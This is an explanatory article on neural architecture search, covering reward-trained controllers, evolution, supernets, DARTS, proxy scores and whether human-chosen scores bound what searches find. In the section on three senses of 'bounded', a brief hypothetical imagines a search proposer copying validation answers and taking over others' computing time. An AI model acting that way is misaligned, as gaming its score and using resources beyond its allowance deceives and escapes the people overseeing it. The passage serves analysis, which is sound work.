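# Neural architecture search: how AI designs neural networks, and how far human-set scoring limits what it finds

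## What is neural architecture search, and what would it mean for it to be bounded?

Neural architecture search is the automated design of neural networks, the kind of program behind modern image recognition, speech recognition and chatbots. Engineers used to design a network's layout by hand, through intuition and trial and error. In architecture search, a program proposes layouts, scores each by a measure that people have chosen, and uses the scores to propose better ones. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the late 1980s. It drew little attention until 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le presented a search based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Researchers published over 1,000 papers on it in the two years before the survey.

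For most of the history of machine learning, according to *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), programs improved themselves only by adjusting the numbers inside a model. The architecture, data, objective and code mostly stayed as people had set them. Researchers now automate the search over all of these, and K. Eric Drexler uses architecture search as an example of automated AI research in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*.

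### A small image classifier

The example here is a network that sorts small photographs into ten kinds. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour pictures of things such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 pixels by 32 and enters the network as 3,072 numbers, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones, mostly by multiplying them by adjustable factors and adding up the products. The last layer produces ten numbers, one for each kind of picture, and the kind with the largest number is the network's answer.

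Training sets the network's adjustable factors, called weights. A training program runs pictures through the network, computes a number called the loss (roughly, how wrong the answers were), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times. Training doesn't change the architecture, which is the number of layers, the operation each one performs, and which layer feeds which.

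A network with enough weights can overfit, which means it memorises its training pictures, including their quirks, and then does badly on new ones. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, illustrate this by training larger and larger networks on an artificial set of points. As the networks grow, the border between the classes bends more closely around the data, until the largest network draws small islands around single points.

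Low loss on the training pictures is therefore weak evidence of a good classifier, so researchers split their data to get better evidence. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020), the source of this classifier, uses 25,000 pictures for training, 25,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Training adjusts the weights using the training set. The search then scores and compares architectures by their accuracy on the validation set. The test set is held out, meaning that neither step uses it, because a search that picks the best of thousands of designs on one set of pictures will pick partly for luck on those pictures.

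### Search space, proposer and score

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in their survey *Neural Architecture Search*, divide the subject into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search can propose. The proposer (their term is "search strategy") generates candidates from that space, and may be a trained controller, an evolutionary procedure, a gradient method, a language model or a random draw. The score is the number used to compare candidates, in the simplest case accuracy on the validation set after training. The division is imperfect because, as White and colleagues note, some methods propose and score candidates together by training one large network that contains them all.

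Dong and Yang's search space is small enough to count by hand. They settled most of the network in advance: it opens with one fixed layer, closes with another that produces the ten numbers, and has fifteen copies of a single module, the cell, in between. The search decides only what goes inside the cell. A cell has four points, and each point connects to every later one, which makes six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations:

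- nothing at all, which cuts the connection;
- a skip connection, which copies the data unchanged;
- a 1-by-1 convolution, which mixes the values at each position of the image using trained weights;
- a 3-by-3 convolution, which does the same over each patch of nine neighbouring positions;
- 3-by-3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the average of its patch.

Five choices on each of six connections give 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 designs, but many of these describe the same network. For example, three of the six connections lead into the last point. If all three are missing, the cell passes nothing on, so all 125 combinations of choices for the other three connections give the same network, which performs no better than chance. Dong and Yang count 6,466 distinct designs.

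Most spaces are far larger. White and colleagues put the common range at a few thousand to over 10<sup>20</sup> architectures, and Elsken and colleagues note that a space may have no upper limit if nobody caps the number of layers. A search space also reflects its designers' opinions. Dong and Yang gave their cell four points so that the space would include cells like those of ResNet, a successful human design. According to both surveys, building knowledge into the space makes good designs easier to find but really new ones less likely.

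White and colleagues write the whole problem in one line:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_{w} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, $a$ is one architecture in it, and $w$ is a setting of that architecture's weights. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$ is the loss on the training pictures, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the validation pictures. "Argmin" means the value of $w$ at which the loss is lowest, so $w^*(a)$ is the setting of the weights that does best on the training pictures for architecture $a$. The right-hand side of the line is the inner training that finds those weights. The left-hand side is the outer search for the architecture whose trained weights do best on the validation pictures. Both are approximate in practice. Dong and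 Yang train each candidate for only 200 passes through the data, and most searches try only a small fraction of their space.

Shukla and colleagues describe problems of this nested form in terms of a leader and a follower. For example, a manufacturer sets a wholesale price, and a retailer then orders the quantity that earns it the most profit. The manufacturer can influence the order only through the price. Similarly, the outer search can influence the weights only by picking an architecture. Inner training then lowers the training loss in whatever way works, including memorising, and if the result is poor, the outer search can only pick a different architecture. Shukla and colleagues add that the follower's best choice need not suit the leader. The follower may also have several equally good choices. Two settings of the weights might fit the training pictures equally well but perform differently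 on new ones, and the formula does not determine which of them training will reach. Dong and Yang trained about half of their designs three times, from different random seeds.

### Three senses of "bounded"

A search like this could be bounded in three senses. The bound could apply to the designs the search can propose, to what the search program does and can access or change while it runs, or to how the finished network will behave in use. It is easy to mistake evidence for one kind of bound for evidence of another.

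The simplest search over the small classifier is Dong and Yang's random search. It draws cells from the menu, obtains each one's validation accuracy after a short training run, and returns the best one when its time budget runs out. Both the designs and the process are bounded, because there are only 15,625 designs and the program can take no other actions.

The network's behaviour is harder to bound. The finished classifier can only answer with one of ten labels, which is a real limit. But it will also give one of those labels to a photograph of a violin, and nothing in the search influenced which one. The same is true of a picture of a cat altered slightly to mislead the network. The search scored accuracy on ordinary pictures, so *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) had to provide a separate dataset on robustness for the same menu of cells. The search is therefore tightly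 bounded in its designs and its process, but the behaviour of the network it returns is bounded in form (ten labels) and much less so in content.

A language model that writes the classifier's code can replace the menu. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, call the set of architectures such a model can reach essentially unbounded. Their own system, AgentNAS, uses a language model to write a first design and then break it into at most 20 slots, each with at most eight interchangeable modules. A conventional search then takes over in a space that is bounded again, at 8<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, combinations of modules. Opening up the designs did not by itself remove the limits on the process or the product. The model that plans the first stage chooses between exploring the data, proposing experiments and stopping; each of the two search stages ends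 after at most 160 evaluations; and test results never reach the system. These limits are still looser than those on random search, because the model can explore the data by running code, which AgentNAS confines to a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer). On an image task, the product is still a classifier that answers with labels.

The opposite combination is also possible. A proposer could be free to run any command on the machine but required to return one of the 15,625 cells in Dong and Yang's menu. During the search, it could still copy the validation answers or take over somebody else's computing time, and counting the possible designs would not reveal this.

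### Choosing the number and choosing the result

In all of these cases, people choose the score used to compare the candidates. A recurring question in the rest of the subject is whether choosing the score also means choosing the result. The small classifier gives some reason to think it does and some reason to doubt it.

The reason to answer yes is that Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 designs, so anyone can now look up the cell with the highest validation accuracy in their table without running a search. Apart from the effect of random seeds, their choice of menu, pictures, training recipe and score determined which cell would win. But they did not know in advance which cell it would be, and an argument that people stay in control because they set the score may require them to foresee the result as well as determine it.

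Nobody can tabulate 10<sup>20</sup> designs, and in a space of that size the outcome depends on the proposer too. Dong and Yang ran ten search methods on their menu and compared the cells that came out. The best method, an evolutionary one, averaged 93.92% accuracy on the test set, against 94.37% for the best cell in the space. Random search managed 93.70%. DARTS, a well-known gradient method, settled on a cell made entirely of skip connections, which scored 54.30%. Dong and Yang suspect that the settings of DARTS suited a different search space, so this is no verdict on gradient methods in general. Still, the menu and the pictures were the same for every method, and the networks that came out were very different. (ResNet, the human design, scored 93.97%, slightly above the average of every method they tried.)

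The other reason to hesitate is that the score is rarely what people want. Validation accuracy stands in for accuracy on new pictures, and perhaps for other, unstated qualities. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it was chosen for, because optimizing the measure rewards anything that raises it, whether or not that serves the original aim.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Keith Hoskin later reworded it, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the new wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audit in British universities. Dong and Yang worried about a version of it in their own field. Their benchmark is meant to measure how well a search method works, but the winning cells are public, so a researcher could design a method to favor their features and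 get a high score without searching any better. They ask users not to do this, and to report the results of several runs.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so it matters how often a metric fails as a target and how badly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat the metric $M$ as the sum of the true goal $G$ and a gap $\xi$, so that $M = G + \xi$, and study what happens to $G$ as candidates are selected for ever higher $M$. Suppose the goal and the gap are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 4 and 1. Then raising the required metric by one point raises the goal by about 4/(4+1) = 0.8 of a point. In this case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, selecting for a higher metric still improves the goal, although the metric can no longer distinguish between candidates at the very top.

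The small classifier looks rather like that. Dong and Yang found that the correlation between validation and test accuracy drops sharply among the top designs, but the better search methods still found cells within a percentage point of the best cell's accuracy.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct the opposite case, in which extreme values of the goal are rare, extreme values of the gap are much less rare, and large gaps go together with small values of the goal. A very high metric then almost always comes from a large gap, and selecting for it drives the expected goal down towards zero. Which case applies depends on how the goal and the gap are distributed and how they are related, and Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that people in real settings have access to neither. A held-out test gives a partial view, limited to the parts of the goal that somebody has thought to test.

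## How does a search program generate and improve candidate architectures?

The ten search methods that Dong and Yang compared differ in how they use past scores to pick the next candidate. Random search ignores past scores. The other classic methods train a second network on them, breed new designs from high-scoring ones, or follow a gradient towards better designs.

### A controller trained by reward

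In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) describe an architecture as a string of symbols. A small neural network, called the controller, proposes architectures by outputting these strings one entry at a time. For an image classifier, it chooses each layer's filter height, filter width and number of filters. A filter is the small patch of weights that a convolution slides across the picture. Heights and widths can be 1, 3, 5 or 7. Each entry becomes an input to the next step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. Extra outputs determine which earlier layers feed the current one.

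For every entry, the controller computes one number per option. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing each result by their total, and the program draws an option at random with those probabilities. Once the string is complete, the program builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward is this accuracy cubed, which widens the gaps between high accuracies. For example, accuracies of 94% and 95% become rewards of 0.831 and 0.857.

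Ordinary training would need to know how the reward changes when one of the controller's weights changes slightly. Nobody can compute that slope directly, because a string of discrete choices stands between the weights and the reward. Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, which estimates the slope of the average reward from samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_{k,t} \mid a_{k,1}, \ldots, a_{k,t-1}; \theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

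Here $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights and $J(\theta)$ for its average reward. The controller has drawn $m$ architectures of $T$ entries each; $a_{k,t}$ is entry $t$ of architecture $k$, and $R_k$ is that architecture's reward. The baseline $b$ is a running average of earlier results. The term $\nabla_\theta \log P$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make an entry more probable. The update therefore makes every choice more likely if its network scored above average and less likely if it scored below.

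An example with invented numbers shows how slowly the probabilities change. Suppose the four filter heights start with a probability of 25% each, the controller draws 3, and the network scores 0.83 against a baseline of 0.80. With a step size of 1, applied directly to the four numbers that go into the softmax, the number for height 3 rises by 0.75 × 0.03 and the other three fall by 0.25 × 0.03. The probability of height 3 goes from 25% to about 25.6%. The same 0.03 is used to update every other choice in the string, including any that made the network worse. Only averaging over many networks separates the useful choices from those that happened to appear alongside them.

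So the method needs many networks. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 for the image task, running 800 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most neural network training) at once. White and colleagues report that this took two weeks, but *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018), which Zoph and Le co-wrote, gives 21 to 28 days.

The best network had a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. This was slightly better than a comparable human design, DenseNet, at 3.74%, though another version of DenseNet had reached 3.46%. People also decided where the pooling layers went and how fast the networks should grow during the search, and they tuned the winner's training settings afterwards. On a second task, predicting the next word in a standard collection of English text, the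 controller designed a new recurrent cell (a module that reads text one word at a time). It reached a perplexity of 62.4, against the previous best of 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The space of cells held about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> designs, and the controller tried at most 15,000, or one in four trillion.

Searching over whole networks on a large collection of pictures would have taken far more computation. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reduced the problem to designing two reusable cells. A normal cell keeps the size of its input image, and a reduction cell halves the height and width. People fix the order of the cells in the network, and the controller designs only their insides. Each cell has five blocks, and each block requires five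 choices: two inputs from earlier outputs, an operation for each input, and a way to combine the results. That makes 50 choices across the two cells. The controller chooses from 13 operations that were already common in published networks. Dong and Yang later built their small classifier on the same plan.

The search tried 20,000 pairs of cells on CIFAR-10, trained each for 20 passes, and then trained the best 250 in full to pick a winner, NASNet-A. With more copies of the cells and fresh weights, NASNet-A correctly classified 82.7% of pictures on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. It was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best published human design and used 28% less computation, though an unpublished human design had reached the same accuracy. The search had never used ImageNet, so this is good evidence that a score on a small task can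 select designs that also do well on a larger one, at least when both tasks are sorting photographs.

The result is weaker evidence that the controller helps. With equal resources, the best network that random search found using the same cells was only a little over one percentage point less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the controller's best. Zoph and colleagues took the small gap as a sign that they had constructed the search space well.

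White and colleagues describe controllers of this kind as "very prominent in the early days". Tree search still treats accuracy as a reward. It makes design choices in a fixed order, with each option opening a new branch, and spends more trials on branches that have done well. Javan Roshtkhari, Toews and Pedersoli (2025) point out in *Iterative Monte Carlo Tree Search for Neural Architecture Search* that the efficiency of the search depends heavily on this order. A few samples are enough if the first choices separate good designs from bad ones, but otherwise the number of branches to explore grows exponentially.

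### Breeding from the best

Evolution needs no controller. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, describe their version as random search plus selection. The program keeps a population of trained networks, which at the start all have random architectures, and then repeats one cycle:

1. Draw a few networks at random from the population.
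2. Take the one with the highest validation accuracy as the parent.
3. Copy its architecture and make one small random change, a mutation.
4. Train the child from scratch, score it and add it to the population.
5. Discard the oldest network in the population, whatever its score.

Readers can easily follow this by hand on Dong and Yang's 15,625 designs. Each cell has four points, numbered 0 to 3, and six connections, listed in the order 0→1, 0→2, 1→2, 0→3, 1→3, 2→3. One character describes each connection, with 3 for a 3-by-3 convolution, 1 for a 1-by-1 convolution, P for pooling, S for a skip connection and N for nothing. The example cell on the benchmark's code page, *NAS-BENCH-201 has been extended to NATS-Bench*, is 33PS3S. A mutation replaces one character.

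Suppose the population has four members and each cycle draws two. From oldest to youngest, with invented scores, the members are:

- A: 33PS3S, 89.0%
- B: SN3P13, 86.0%
- C: 13NSN3, 89.5%
- D: PS1N3P, 84.0%

| Round | Drawn | Parent | Mutation | Child | Score | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | A | third connection, P to 3 | E: 333S3S | 90.8% | A |
| 2 | B, C | C | first connection, 1 to P | F: P3NSN3 | 89.1% | B |
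| 3 | C, E | E | sixth connection, S to 3 | G: 333S33 | 90.3% | C |

After three rounds, the population is D, E, F and G, and the best network so far is E. A has been removed, but E retains five of A's six connections. D was the worst of the original four but outlasted the other three because it was the youngest, and it will be removed in the next round.

The second round shows why scores can mislead. In cell C, nothing leaves point 1, so changing the first connection doesn't affect the output. C and F are therefore effectively the same network, and the 0.4-point gap between their scores represents chance variation from training with different random starting weights.

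Older versions of evolution discard the worst network in the sample and keep good ones indefinitely. Real and colleagues suspect that this lets a network that scored well by luck stay in the population for a whole experiment and fill it with its offspring. If the program discards the oldest network instead, a design can last only by passing from parent to child and scoring well each time the program retrains it. They tested this in an artificial space where noisy scores were the only difficulty, and discarding the oldest worked better there too. They consider the explanation plausible rather than settled.

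The full experiment kept a population of 100 networks, drew samples of 25 and trained 20,000 networks in total, which took 450 GPUs about seven days. Real and colleagues ran evolution, the NASNet controller and random search five times each on the NASNet cells, using the same code for training and scoring. Evolution improved faster at first, reaching half of the eventual accuracy in roughly half the time. By the end, evolution and the controller found similarly accurate networks, and both beat random search. The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% on ImageNet at about NASNet-A's size and 83.9% after the team enlarged it to 469 million weights.

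The evolved networks also needed less computation to run than the controller's, although the score counted only accuracy. Real and colleagues offer a guess at the reason, which they did not test. Many machines train candidates in parallel, so a fast network joins the population early and can start producing children while slower ones are still training. If that is right, the way the program scheduled its work made the search select for speed as well as accuracy.

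Evolutionary search is still common. Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Bi-population with Uniform Sampling*, use it to pursue several objectives at once. They argue that in existing methods, populations become too alike and barely explore networks of extreme complexity. In other recent systems, a language model writes the mutations, which would otherwise be random.

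### One network that holds all the candidates

The controller and the evolutionary search both train each candidate from scratch, record a single score and discard the weights. Pham and colleagues identified this repeated training as the main use of computation and eliminated most of it. Their method, ENAS, builds one large network, called the supernet, that contains every candidate as a subnetwork.

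Dong and Yang's menu shows how much this can save. A cell with all five operations on each of its six connections holds 30 operations, but only the 12 convolutions have weights to train. Each convolution belongs to 3,125 of the 15,625 designs, so a training step for one design also changes the weights of thousands of others.

ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, the program holds the controller fixed, samples designs from it, and trains the shared weights on the training pictures, one design at a time. In the second, it holds the shared weights fixed and updates the controller about 2,000 times with the REINFORCE rule, using a design's accuracy on a small batch of validation pictures as the reward. At the end, the program samples several designs, keeps the one that does best on a single batch, and trains it from scratch. The search for cells took less than half a day on one GPU.

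The shared weights are a compromise among many designs, so a design's score in the supernet is only a proxy for how it would perform if trained alone. Recent papers try to make the compromise fairer. According to *Debiased One-Shot NAS Via Density-Aware Sampling* (Javan Roshtkhari, Toews and Pedersoli, 2026), designs that pull the shared weights in similar directions help train one another, while unusual designs do not get this help. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *HEP-NAS*, split the supernet into several smaller ones so that fewer designs share each set of weights. *Neural Architecture Search by Learning a Hierarchical Search Space* (2025) uses tree search to choose which designs to train, because uniform sampling from a large space rarely picks any particular design.

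### Blending the operations

ENAS still needs a controller and random draws, because a connection carries either a convolution or a skip connection and nothing in between. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, allowed the in-between cases. During the search, every connection carries all the operations at once, in a weighted blend:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

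Here $x$ is the data entering the connection, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of operations, $o(x)$ is the result of applying operation $o$ to $x$, and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable number for that operation. The fraction is the softmax again. With five operations and every $\alpha_o$ at zero, each operation contributes 20% of the blend. If the number for the 3-by-3 convolution rises to 1 and the others stay at zero, the convolution's share becomes $e/(e+4)$, about 40%, and the others fall to about 15% each. Because the shares change smoothly, the validation loss has a slope with respect to the architecture, and the outer search can follow it downhill as ordinary training does.

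The exact slope would require finishing the inner training after every small change to $\alpha$. DARTS replaces this with two alternating steps:

1. Change $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha), \alpha)$.
2. Change $w$ in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$.

The long expression in step 1 is the validation loss after one imagined training step of size $\xi$. It accounts for how the weights will respond to a change in the architecture. Setting $\xi$ to zero takes less computation but leaves out that response.

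Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a miniature problem that has one architecture number and one weight, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = (w - \alpha)^2$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$. Full inner training would always end at $w = \alpha$. The validation loss would then be $\alpha^2 - 2\alpha + 1 = (\alpha - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $\alpha = 1$. A search with $\xi = 0$ treats $w$ as a constant, so it follows the slope $w - 2$, which is zero at $w = 2$. Since inner training keeps $w$ equal to $\alpha$, the search settles at $\alpha = 2$ instead of the correct $\alpha = 1$. With the imagined step included, it settles at $\alpha = 2/(1 + 2\xi)$, which equals 1 when $\xi = 0.5$. The practical difference on CIFAR-10 was modest, with a test error of 2.76% with the imagined step and 3.00% without it.

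The choice of pictures used to set the architecture mattered more. When Liu and colleagues merged the training and validation pictures and alternately fitted the architecture $\alpha$ and the weights $w$ to the same pool, the error rose to 4.16%, worse than random search. They suspect that the architecture overfitted the pictures, as weights do.

At the end of the search, DARTS rounds the blend. In the simplest version, each connection keeps only the operation with the largest share. For their image cells, Liu and colleagues kept the two strongest incoming connections at each point. The program then trains the rounded network from scratch. In the example above, rounding would keep an operation that made up 40% of the blend and delete the other 60%, so the final network may behave quite differently from the one the search optimized. Liu and colleagues name this mismatch as a weakness, and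 DARTS's all-skip cell on Dong and Yang's menu shows how badly a search of this kind can end. DARTS is still a standard method, and in 2026 Shukla and colleagues still present its blend and alternating steps as the core of gradient-based search.

The table compares computing time in GPU-days (one GPU running for one day). Later chips were faster, so only the large gaps are informative. Cutout is a training aid that blanks out patches of the training images.

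| Method | Networks trained during the search | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 test error | With cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 16,800 to 22,400 | 3.65% | not reported |
| NASNet-A | 20,000 | 2,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 20,000 | 3,150 | 3.34% | 3.12% |
| ENAS | one supernet | about 0.5 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS | one blended network, four times | 4 | not reported | 2.76% |

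The figure for DARTS excludes the one GPU-day spent choosing among its four runs and the final training of the chosen architecture. Even so, the compute needed for the search fell by a factor of several hundred in about a year, while the error barely changed.

The last four rows use similar cells, which may explain much of why their results are alike. Liu and colleagues took 24 random designs from their own space, trained each briefly, and kept the best. Its error was 3.29%, half a percentage point worse than DARTS, and they concluded that the design of the space matters a great deal. Pham and colleagues got a much worse result from random choice, 6.77% against 3.54% for ENAS, but they trained only one random pair of cells, while Liu and colleagues were already doing a kind of search by picking the best of 24.

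### Designs that the sampler almost never reaches

If the results depend so much on the search space, an obvious step is to widen it. Cell-based spaces fix the network's overall outline, which excludes networks with a different one. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022) instead defines the space with a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules like those linguists use for sentences. One rule might replace "block" with two blocks in sequence, another with two blocks side by side whose outputs the network adds, and a third with a single operation. A few such rules can generate entire families of networks.

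The usual way to draw a random network from a grammar is to start with one symbol for the whole network and apply random rules until only operations remain. Artykbayev, Rapp and colleagues (2026), in *IBUS*, found that this procedure rarely produced skip connections or convolutions in einspace, the leading grammar-based space, although the grammar allows both.

Skip connections are ordinary components. When Zoph and Le removed all of them from one of the networks their controller had found, its error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%. In Dong and Yang's search space, a uniform random draw gives each of the six connections a one-in-five chance of being a skip connection, so 74% of draws include at least one.

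A toy grammar shows how a pattern can be possible but rare. Suppose a block becomes two blocks in sequence with probability 1/4, two blocks side by side with probability 1/4, and one of five equally likely operations with probability 1/2. A 3-by-3 convolution with a skip connection around it requires the side-by-side rule, then a plain copy on one side and the convolution on the other. The copy and the convolution each have probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10, and either can be on either side, so the pattern appears at a given block with probability 1/4 × 2 × 1/100, or 0.5%. Einspace's rules are different, but probabilities multiply in the same way whenever a useful pattern needs several particular choices in a row.

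A grammar may allow a pattern that is very unlikely to appear when a random procedure generates networks from the grammar. A description of the search space does not show this limit, so the people who write the grammar may believe that the search is free to find the pattern. Selection by score does not solve the problem, because evolution can only create new candidates from networks it has already generated.

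Artykbayev and colleagues propose an alternative, IBUS, which builds networks from the bottom up. It starts with a pool of basic operations. At each step it picks pieces from the pool, combines them in a random way, and adds the result to the pool if it is valid. It thus builds larger networks from smaller ones that already work. Among 2,000 random networks from each method, those from IBUS contained far more skip connections and convolutions. The pool can also start with blocks from existing designs, such as ResNet and the vision transformer (an image network built on the same principle as language models), which lets the search try hybrids of them.

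Artykbayev and colleagues then ran the same evolutionary search, with the same settings, on both. IBUS had the higher average accuracy on all seven tasks, which included images and text, and its largest gain was 13.7 percentage points. IBUS combines a new search space with a new way of sampling, so the accuracy comparison does not show how much each contributed.

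## How are candidates scored, and does the score track real quality?

All of these methods depend on the score. For an image classifier, the most reliable score is validation accuracy after full training, but measuring it takes too much compute for most searches. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, trained four candidates for 600 passes each through CIFAR-10, which took six GPU-days, or a day and a half per candidate. At that rate, the 20,000 candidates in the NASNet search would have taken one GPU 82 years. Searches therefore use a proxy score, which takes less compute, in place of the score people want.

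### Ways to avoid full training

*An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes shorter training as the most intuitive way to save computing time. The NASNet search relied on shorter training, and Li and Talwalkar used a version called early stopping. It trains every candidate for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, and trains those four times as long, repeating this up to a limit of 300 passes. Most candidates drop out early, so each took an average of 19 minutes of GPU time.

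A search can also use a smaller dataset, as the NASNet search did, or a smaller network. DARTS searches with a stack of 8 cells but builds its final network from 20. A supernet saves more time. Li and Talwalkar estimate that it takes about 0.8 minutes per candidate, including the candidate's share of the time spent training the supernet.

A learned predictor is a second model that estimates a candidate's accuracy from a description of its design. The search fully trains some candidates, fits the predictor to their results, uses it to choose which candidates to train next, and refits it as new results come in.

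Zero-cost proxies need no training. An early one, from *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, uses the fact that many units in a network output zero unless their input is positive. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given picture, and together the units form a binary code. For example, the eight-unit codes 10110010 and 10110011 differ in only one place. If an untrained network gives two pictures nearly the same code, it processes them in nearly the same way, which suggests that it will be hard to train to tell them apart. The proxy compares the codes for a small batch of pictures and gives higher scores to networks whose codes differ more. Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, timed 13 zero-cost proxies and found that computing one took 2.6 seconds on average on an ordinary processor.

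### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A search mainly needs to know which candidates are better than others, so researchers judge a proxy by comparing its ranking with the ranking after full training. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of candidates:

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidates, $N_c$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $N_d$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they agree on half of the pairs, as they would by chance. A tau of 0.5 means they agree on three pairs in four.

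Li and Talwalkar's four candidates, from four runs of DARTS, are a small example. The errors are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images misclassified.

| Candidate | Error after 100 passes | Rank | Error after 600 passes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.63 | 2 | 2.92 | 2 |
| B | 7.67 | 3 | 2.77 | 1 |
| C | 8.38 | 4 | 3.00 | 3 |
| D | 7.51 | 1 | 3.05 | 4 |

The four candidates form six pairs. A beats C and B beats C at both lengths, so two pairs agree. The other four (A and B, A and D, B and D, C and D) change order, so tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. Anyone who stopped at 100 passes would have chosen D, which finished last. But with only four candidates, a tau this low could easily be chance, since 9 of the 24 possible orders give −0.33 or lower.

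Another common measure, Spearman's correlation, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It uses the same scale from −1 to 1, and for these four candidates it is −0.4.

### Short training and supernets against full training

A larger test needs a set of designs that have all been trained already. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) provided the first public table of such results. It covers about 423,000 distinct designs, built from cells with at most seven points, nine connections and a choice of three operations. The team trained every design three times at each of four lengths (4, 12, 36 and 108 passes through the training data), which took over 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. Other researchers can simulate a search by looking up the results. Dong and Yang then built a table for a set of designs that also suits supernet methods, and recorded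 results after every pass. Both tables are still in use, for example in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper on optimization methods.

Across the designs in Ying and colleagues' table, validation and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.999 after 108 passes through the training data. Dong and Yang found a weaker link among the very best designs, but overall, validation accuracy after full training is a good guide to test accuracy. Scores from shorter training runs are much less dependable. Ying and colleagues found a relatively low rank correlation between accuracies at different training lengths, and two search methods that rely on short runs showed none of their usual gain in speed.

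Scores from short training track quality better in some settings. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared how designs for labeling every pixel in a picture ranked during a search and after longer training. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was 0.904 for 20 random designs and 0.734 for 20 designs from a trained controller. The lower figure may reflect a narrower range of quality, since the controller's designs were better than the random ones.

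When candidates are nearly equal, even full training can't rank them reliably. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Antoine Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 32 random designs from the DARTS space twice, changing only the random seed, and got a tau of 0.48 between the two rankings. A design's accuracy changed by only 0.13 percentage points on average, but that was enough to reorder the list. Changing the number of cells instead gave a tau of 0.54, so searching with a shallower network changed the ranking no more than a new seed did.

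Jeong and colleagues use short training only as a filter in their 2026 system. They rank candidates by the proxy score and then retrain the top eight in full before choosing.

Supernets rank designs less accurately. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) trained each cell in a space of 32 tiny recurrent cells ten times from scratch, then compared the resulting ranking with those from ten supernets. The average tau was −0.004, no better than chance. On NAS-Bench-101, tau fell from 0.441 for cells of up to three points to 0.195 for cells of up to seven, as more designs had to share weights.

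Yu and colleagues then gave two search methods the true accuracies from the table in place of the supernet's scores. They estimated the chance that a method's best result in ten runs would beat the best of ten random draws. This chance rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO, which uses a learned predictor. This is strong evidence that the score had limited these searches more than the proposer had.

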